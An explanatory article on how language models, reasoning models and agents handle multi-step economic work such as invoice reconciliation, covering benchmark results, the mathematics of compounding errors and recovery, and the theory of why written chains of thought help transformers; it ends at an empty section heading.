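# Reasoning models and agents: how AI systems became capable of multi-step economic work

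## Language models, reasoning models and agents

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Around 2023, the best of these models became able to work through problems with several steps that depend on one another. Developers have since built them into agents, which can open files, run programs, search the web and return finished work. As of late 2026, some agents work on a single assignment for days. Much of the disagreement about AI and work comes from confusing what agents can attempt with how reliable their results are.

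### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of them, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A 300-word memo takes perhaps 400 such rounds. In symbols, the model gives a text of n tokens the probability

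P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. Nothing in the procedure goes back to revise. Once a wrong figure is in the text, every later token depends on it just as it would on a right one. And since the choice of token usually involves some chance, the same request can produce a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday.

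The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and, where it predicts badly, adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. If it is given the sentence "Please reconcile these invoices", it may well continue with a second request, because requests often come in lists in its training text.

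Instruction tuning turns a base model into something an office could use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its base model GPT-3. People wrote examples of good responses and compared other responses, and OpenAI used their preferences as a training signal. That last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

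Human raters can score almost anything, but slowly and at some expense. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. A program can confirm that a column adds up to $3,500, but it can't as easily confirm that a memo is clear or that its advice is sound. This helps explain why, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems made significant progress in mathematics and logic puzzles, where each step can be checked.

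After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Any information specific to the current job must therefore be in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the request, any documents and everything the model has written so far. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed a limited context window and a failure to learn from experience among that model's weaknesses. Unlike an employee, a model that has closed a company's books eleven times brings nothing from that work to the twelfth unless a person or a piece of software puts it in the context window.

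### Sixty documents, a spreadsheet and a memo

Multi-step economic work is paid work in which later steps depend on earlier ones and the result must be usable. For example, a small manufacturer closing its books for November might have a folder of sixty supplier documents, nearly all invoices, and a ledger in its accounting system of what it believes it owes. Someone has to match each document to its ledger entry, list the mismatches in a spreadsheet with a cause for each, and write the finance director a one-page memo on what to correct.

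Suppose the documents total $212,400 and the ledger totals $208,900. The $3,500 gap exists because nobody booked an invoice for $4,700 or a credit note for $1,200, which a supplier issues to reduce what the firm owes.

Now suppose that whoever does the job mistakes the credit note for an invoice. The documents then seem to total $214,800, the gap grows to $5,900, and the director is asked in the memo to approve a correction that is $2,400 too large. The spreadsheet adds up and the memo matches it, so only someone who goes back to the credit note will find the mistake.

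Agents make slips like this in tests. On *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a set of financial spreadsheet tasks, the best of 20 agents passed 16% of them, and most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment. Some agents, given a bi-weekly pay schedule, entered the full monthly salary twice a month, an error that carries into every total below that line.

An agent's work must also be usable. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems, that one assignment may call for an updated workbook, a report and changes to business records, which must all agree. A reconciliation case in *OfficeTown* (2026) gives the agent 35 starting files and requires it to produce Excel workpapers without changing the originals. An agent that found every discrepancy but overwrote the source ledger would not meet these requirements.

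A single answer is not enough here because nobody knows at the start which documents matter. The $3,500 gap appears only after the matching, and there is no reason to look for a credit note until then.

### A chatbot, a reasoning model and an agent on the same job

A basic chatbot is an instruction-tuned model behind a chat window. It can calculate the gap between the two totals and give a decent procedure for reconciling accounts. But it starts its answer immediately, and if the first sentence attributes the gap to a missing invoice for $3,500, the rest of the reply will probably build on that guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning started with "sugar cube" and forced an interpretation of each line to fit. A reasoning model considered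 a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean".

The second system wrote out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before an answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. With the invoices pasted in, it can look for a single item of $3,500, fail to find one, and try combinations until it finds that $4,700 minus $1,200 gives that amount. The extra tokens require more test-time compute, which is computation used while answering rather than during training. The final output is still text, so without tools the model cannot open the folder to fetch a document that nobody pasted in, or create a spreadsheet file.

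An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the results and selects its next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold (some authors say "harness"), supplies the tools, runs the loop and manages memory. On the invoice job, the model writes a request to list the folder. The scaffold carries it out and puts the list of files into the context window. The model then requests the ledger and runs a short program to match the entries, which leaves two documents unmatched. It opens both, identifies one as a credit note and writes the spreadsheet. If all goes well, it also checks the memo against the spreadsheet before it stops.

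Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. A workflow that pulls the total from each document and subtracts the ledger figure might work well in an ordinary month, but it would have no step for credit notes unless a programmer had foreseen them. An agent can choose its next step, but Anthropic says this freedom brings higher running costs and errors that compound. In practice, language models, reasoning models and agents overlap, since many agents run on reasoning models and many chat products now have tools.

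An agent can use tools over many steps and still get the wrong result, as one run in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark, which the data company Mercor built with the finance software firm Ramp, consists of 160 accounting tasks; the reconciliations need 7.5 files each on average. In the run, an agent had to compare a ledger of costs advanced on behalf of clients with the general ledger. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it found the workbooks, established that both balances were zero and reported that they agreed, with a small labelling error to fix. It missed the main error, which was that $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees had been recorded as ordinary expenses instead of in the account under review. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that explained how to treat them. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

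### From 2022 to late 2026

The parts of such a system arrived over about four years.

- **January 2022:** Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models solve more reasoning problems when the prompt contains a few examples with the intermediate steps written out.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored far above its predecessor on many professional exams and which the company still described as "not fully reliable".
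- **September 2024:** OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model which, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to make productive use of a chain of thought.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which set out stage by stage how it had made a reasoning model of its own.
- **2025:** Developers brought out agents that write code or operate a computer, among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.
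- **Late 2026:** Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, can carry work across several days and sessions with suitable orchestration, and Xu and colleagues report that they have taken over part of the checking and revising that people used to do.

### Whether it can, how often it does, and whether it pays

The statement "AI can now reconcile accounts" could mean that a system has done so at least once, that it does so nearly every time, or that a firm would save money by using it. These are claims about capability, reliability and economic value, respectively, and each needs different evidence.

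One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, but measuring its reliability takes repeated attempts. A common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task. The same agent can look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on whether it is judged by its chance of succeeding at least once or every time. For example, if an agent gets the invoice job right half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight.

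Benchek and colleagues measured both by giving nine models eight attempts at each task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved the most tasks at least once (21.5%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most all eight times (2.6%). Many of the failures were partial, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, graded point by point, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. The low scores are weak evidence about ordinary bookkeeping, because the benchmark's makers deliberately picked tasks that earlier models did badly on, and developers have released stronger models since the results came out in July 2026. The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is harder to attribute to the choice of tasks.

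Better models could close some of that distance, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability does not follow automatically from capability, so a strong system can be erratic and a weaker one dependable within a narrow range. Across 15 models, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Besides counting successes, it measures whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its failures and how much damage those failures do. If two agents misread the credit note equally often, the one that marks the entry as doubtful is more useful to the finance director.

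*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that, on tasks both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while one agent scaffold cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. These figures exclude the human work of checking the agents' output, which also affects the agents' economic value.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, put that person into the sum. Let H be the time an expert needs to do the task alone, M the time the model takes, R the time an expert needs to review the result, and w the share of results that pass. If the expert redoes every rejected task from scratch, the expected time is

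M + R + (1 − w) × H,

which is less than H only when M + R is less than w × H. Review has to cost less than the work it saves. On their tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, needed under five minutes and beat the human expert's version 39% of the time. That makes roughly 113 minutes against 158, so using it paid, though a raw speed advantage of 90 times shrank to 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, the comparison was about 110 minutes against 50, and experts would have been quicker without it.

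The calculation understates the model's benefit because a sensible expert would often repair a weak draft instead of throwing it away. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which makes the benefit look larger. Newer models have raised w, which helps, but Lijo (2026) calculates from these figures in *Counting the Bandages* that even a flawless model would make the expert at most 3.6 times faster if review time stayed the same.

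Time savings can mislead if users skip the review. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time but passes on both errors. To account for this, Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors let through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The model's running cost can also mislead. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) observes that a cheaper run can raise the total cost of a job if it leads to more rework.

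Some vendors build the review into the product. Bacudo (2026), in *Maxio launches AI agents for finance teams in billing*, describes seven agents that prepare actions for a person to approve. Whether such a product saves time depends heavily on how long a proper review takes. Suppose the monthly invoice job takes five hours by hand and the agent gets it right half the time. If the bookkeeper can check the reconciliation in half an hour, and redoes it by hand when it is wrong, the firm saves an average of two hours a month. If checking means going back through all sixty documents and takes three hours, the firm loses an average of half an hour a month.

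## How errors accumulate over many steps

In the invoice job, one misread credit note spoils the memo, however well the agent handles the other fifty-nine documents. The simplest model of such work assumes n steps, all of them necessary, each with the same probability p of success whatever happened in the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If each of the sixty documents counts as one step, an agent with 99% accuracy has a 55% chance of reading them all correctly, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a 94% chance.

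The formula also runs backwards. Setting pⁿ to one half and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

the number of steps an agent completes without error half the time. That is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The move from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, yet it lengthens the task tenfold, as much as the nine points before it did. The error rate, 1 − p, is what counts. When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so a tenth of the errors means ten times the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and argue from it that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress.

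If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, raising its chance of success from 50% to 80% requires tasks about a third as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate described agents' results well. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), however, Ord now thinks the rate probably declines as a task goes on.

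### LeCun's argument against long outputs

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same arithmetic to tokens. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that every token has some probability of taking the text out of the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is e, an answer of n tokens stays in the set with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He said developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, but there are far too many possible prompts to cover. He proposed building systems that plan an answer before turning it into text. In September 2025 he was still telling a seminar that current models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

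The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether errors behave as the formula requires. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Models' ability to write long, coherent answers does not settle the matter, because the formula allows for it if the per-token error rate, e, is low enough. With e at 1%, a 400-token memo would stay correct less than 2% of the time, which is plainly wrong for current models. With e at 0.001%, it would stay correct 99.6% of the time, and the decay would still be exponential.

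It requires, to begin with, that every token matter equally. In a memo, "the gap is due to" and "the gap comes from" do the same job, while $1,200 and $12,000 do not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore give a small number k of key tokens one error rate and the rest a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In one measurement, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong, the whole answer will be correct about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. If the number of key tokens stopped growing beyond some length, reliability would stop falling too. This model combines findings from other research, and nobody has yet measured its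 three quantities together on one benchmark. It also gives less reason for optimism about office work than about essays, because sixty documents contain at least sixty figures that matter, and longer jobs usually involve more.

Errors are also not independent of one another, which can make error-free runs more common. Suppose a folder holds twenty credit notes, and in 5% of runs the agent misunderstands what a credit note is and gets all twenty wrong. Each note still has a 95% chance of being handled correctly, but 95% of runs are free of errors, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The runs that fail are worse, though, because every note in them is wrong.

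The assumption that errors are permanent drew the sharpest reply. In a forum debate, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one participant pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can give a wrong answer, revise it and finish with a right one, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. Another answered that a model's own output gradually carries it away from the human text it learned from, into situations where it has seen few examples of how to recover. On this view, a model can recover from a grammatical slip because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. Recovering from a mistake in a scientific paper should be harder, because scientists do not publish their false starts. Whether a model can recover therefore depends on its training and has to be tested, since no formula can rule it out in advance.

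### Adding recovery

Suppose the agent notices a failed step with probability d and tries again, with the same chances as before. Its eventual success rate s at that step is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, noticing and succeeding later:

s = p + (1 − p) × d × s, which gives s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d).

Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, and notices and retries 90% of its failures. Its effective success rate per step is then about 99.5%. Success over 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 59%, with only about five extra attempts. Catching nine errors in ten therefore helps nearly as much as making a tenth as many errors. But the benefit depends heavily on how many failures the agent notices. If it notices only half, success over 100 steps is 7%.

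*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system split the task into single moves and sampled the model's answer for each one repeatedly until one candidate had enough votes. Without correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing this. Voting worked because the model's errors on a given move were mostly unrelated to one another, and because the puzzle divides neatly into small steps of a known kind, which few office jobs do.

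The recovery formula omits a lot, including how hard it is to raise d. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate steps, while the formula assumes that a detected error will also be located and corrected. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), finds that models without outside evidence do not reliably correct their own reasoning and can make it worse. An outside check helps only with the errors it can detect. For example, checking the memo against the spreadsheet would not catch the misread credit note.

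A model that tries again can repeat mistakes from its earlier attempts. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers chosen by seven open models repeated a mistake already in the context. One agent in *KellyBench* (2026), a test of long-running betting decisions, sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row, although at one point it said it would now try "proper command execution". *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models did better when they started over without seeing the failed program than when they tried to repair it. This advantage disappeared by 7 billion parameters, which is still a small model.

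Starting over is harder when the first attempt has changed something. An agent that posts a wrong entry to a ledger has to reverse it, because deleting the mistake from the agent's own history doesn't change the ledger. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze 319 runs of a planning task after an agent had saved a wrong value, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over, and counted how many of the next few entries were correct. The share of correct entries was 51% with a neutral note in the history and 66% with a note that identified the error and gave the correct value. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value all along, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

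The source runs also suggest how often mistakes go unnoticed. Agents declared 1,074 of those tasks finished, but 393 of them had a wrong value in place. In each of the 393, the tool had confirmed that the value was saved, which showed that the action went through but not that the value was correct.

### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early experiment on compounding errors. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing any two that are adjacent. Each problem can be drawn as a graph that shows how intermediate results feed into later ones, so the researchers could vary the problem's size and trace where an answer went wrong.

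Researchers found that ChatGPT multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect at the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. When the researchers traced the errors, they usually found more correct calculations on wrong inputs than wrong calculations on correct inputs. The models could mostly do the individual steps but were working from earlier results that were already wrong.

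Dziri and colleagues concluded that such models might be inherently limited, and gave a proof that allows for some recovery. If a correct state goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one comes right with probability at most c, then over a long task the chance of being right cannot stay above

c / (c + ε).

*Faith and Fate* assumes that c, the chance that a step corrects an earlier error, is tiny, because a calculation on a wrong number reaches the right result only by luck. If the error rate per step, ε, is 1% and c is 0.1%, the chance of success approaches 9% as the number of steps grows. An agent that checks its earlier work could have a higher c. If c were 9%, the limit would be 90%, so success could level off instead of falling toward zero. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing a model of this kind against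 the purely exponential one, using systems with an automatic checker. The mathematics in *Faith and Fate* holds up better than its pessimism about the technology, which was based on models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length.

### A running sum in 2025

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they cannot keep doing it. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

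All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. The models were almost perfect at looking up values alone or adding pairs of numbers alone, so the difficulty lay in keeping a running total while doing both.

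Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest it occurs because a model trained to predict likely text will continue the pattern set by a string of wrong sums.

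Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake. It makes the rest of the run worse, and recovery therefore less likely, which the formula doesn't account for because it treats p and d as constant. It cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run.

With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards completing the task correctly rather than producing likely text, and the software removed old chains of thought, so each turn began afresh. Asking non-reasoning models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Asking them to check the previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks contained mistakes and filled the context window. Dropping old turns from the history helped, but this suits a running sum, which needs only the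 latest total, better than a reconciliation, which may need an invoice from forty steps back.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Few short tests would detect the difference between those per-step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.8%.

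Adding up a list is much easier than most paid work, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting a mistake later. The authors also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

### Follow-ups in 2026

The nearest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tests a task closer to bookkeeping. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time, numbering each record, adding two figures and flagging any code it had seen before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never misnumbered a record, and errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the earlier occurrences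 were by then further back, so no single value of p describes even this simple task.

Serval then added ten to one record number in the history. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs recovered, usually within one step. This agrees with Pakhomov and colleagues' result that giving the model an accurate statement of the current state helps more than relying on it to detect the error.

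Sinha's finding that reasoning eliminates self-conditioning has held up only in part. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro did not change. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 lost about six points, though the two sets contained only 10 and 13 problems. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect for the open models. The two studies may differ because Sinha's reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, while Cheng's had to read the mistakes closely, as an agent does when it revises its own work.

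Errors carried forward are also common in realistic work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of failures for GPT-5.4, rising to 69% for Kimi K2.6. The most common of these problems was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier.

Stronger models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, in which each stage must follow from the one before. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model working through Codex showed the smallest drop of the systems compared, so how quickly errors accumulate depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

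## Writing out intermediate steps

A language model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. This is largely due to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. The top layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and every token went through all of them, whether it was the word "the" or the answer to a long sum. Within a layer, the model does a huge number of calculations in parallel. But a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how much of this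 dependent work, called serial computation, the model can do for one token.

Writing a token gets around the limit. The model takes the new token as input on its next pass, so a result that took 96 layers to produce is available to the first layer, and the model has another 96 layers to build on it.

Suppose a supplier bills 48 units at $25 each, takes 10% off and adds $60 for delivery. A model that answers immediately must produce $1,140 straight after the question, which means multiplying, discounting and adding in order on the way up a single stack. A model that writes out its steps might produce this:

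48 × 25 = 1,200. 1,200 less 10% = 1,080. 1,080 + 60 = 1,140.

When the model reaches the last figure, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. A toy transformer that can do only two such operations per token could succeed by writing out the steps but would fail if it answered directly. A large model can do three and may well get this invoice right either way, but a long enough calculation would exceed what any fixed number of layers can do per token. Writing the steps takes perhaps thirty tokens instead of three or four.

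### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Theorists have made this argument precise using two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers however long the input, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In NC¹, the number of layers can also grow, but only with the logarithm of the length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it. The 2026 overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

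Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two kinds of school mathematics problem, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every such problem directly, unless its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. With written steps, a transformer of constant size is enough. Four layers suffice for the equations and five for the arithmetic, where each step copies out the expression with one more operation completed. To keep every number within a fixed vocabulary, the proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

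The same researchers then trained small transformers on a million examples of each task. Three-layer models trained to write out the steps were almost perfect, even on sets of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers, and got worse as the problems grew.

That comparison has a weakness, because a model trained on worked solutions also receives more information about how to solve the problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) controlled for this by training some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them read those results back as input. One task was to track five objects through a long list of rearrangements, which theorists believe no fixed number of layers can do for lists of every length. Without written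 steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five. Training them to predict the intermediate results did not fix this. Only the models that could write down the results and use them did the task well.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, each recording one gate's output. But a short chain adds little. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes for an input of n tokens. The middle column below ignores constant factors.

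| Tokens written | For a 1,000-token input | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at most, with no known problem on which it helps |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything that needs only a fixed number of states updated item by item, such as the five objects |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a network of one-way links connects one point to another |
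| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The fourth row applies when an auditor asks whether money could have passed from one company to another through a list of transfers. A million tokens is a lot to write for a list that fits on a few pages, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

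These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training would find that setting. They also idealize the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture, while those by Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length. Nor do the theorems explain why models struggle with a common office task, adding up a list of numbers. This task lies within TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle total a long column without writing anything. Yet in Sinha and colleagues' test, even very large models could add up only a handful of numbers this way. The limit on serial computation can't explain that failure. More likely, training on ordinary text never taught the models to add a list in one go, since such text contains plenty of sums done one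 line at a time.

### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

Researchers found that writing out steps helped models before they had a theory of why. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. For a long addition, the scratchpad held the digits worked out so far and the carry. When evaluating polynomials, a model trained to answer directly got 31.8% right, and one trained to use a scratchpad got 50.7%. With only a few examples in the prompt instead of training, the scores were 8.8% without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one.

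Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompting did not need the extra training. Before each question, they gave the model eight examples with solutions worked out in ordinary prose. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (another name for weights), scored 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the steps.

They also tested other explanations for the gain, using a smaller Google model called LaMDA that scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave the answer before the steps. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough, and the steps had to come before the answer. Li and colleagues point out that their theory predicts the result with the dots, since a dot carries no intermediate result back to the model's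 first layer.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the worked examples as well. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let a version of GPT-3 write its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The wording mattered, since accuracy on MultiArith was only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." A single sentence cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability, and the standard prompt had failed to bring it out.

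### Taking a vote

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so it can produce several different chains for one question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains per question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a document is an invoice or a credit note, and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time. With five attempts, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

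10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

Voting over five attempts raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and voting over 41 raises it to about 90%. If each attempt were right only 40% of the time, voting over five would lower accuracy to about 32%.

Real gains are usually smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because a model that averages 60% can have very different chances of success on different questions. If it always gets the same 60 questions in a hundred right and the other 40 wrong, voting changes nothing. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, where a correct total can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong totals are all different. But a program must be able to compare the final answers, so a plain vote wouldn't work on forty versions of a memo.

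### Why small models gained little

PaLM came in three sizes, and on GSM8K a chain of thought helped the larger ones far more.

| Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that did not make sense. They also examined 45 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model got wrong. That model had left out a step in 18 of them, and the largest model corrected 12 of those. The largest model corrected only 6 of the 20 problems that the smaller model had misunderstood.

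The pⁿ formula shows why this matters. Suppose a problem has four steps, and a model that answers directly is right 10% of the time. If the model writes out the steps and gets each one right 50% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 6% of the time, which is worse than answering directly. At 90% per step, the chain succeeds 66% of the time.

Yet Feng and colleagues' tiny three-layer transformers wrote long chains of steps almost without error after training on a million examples of a single task. PaLM needed its size because it had to learn the method from eight examples, without special training, and apply it to questions about anything.

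### The dispute over emergent abilities

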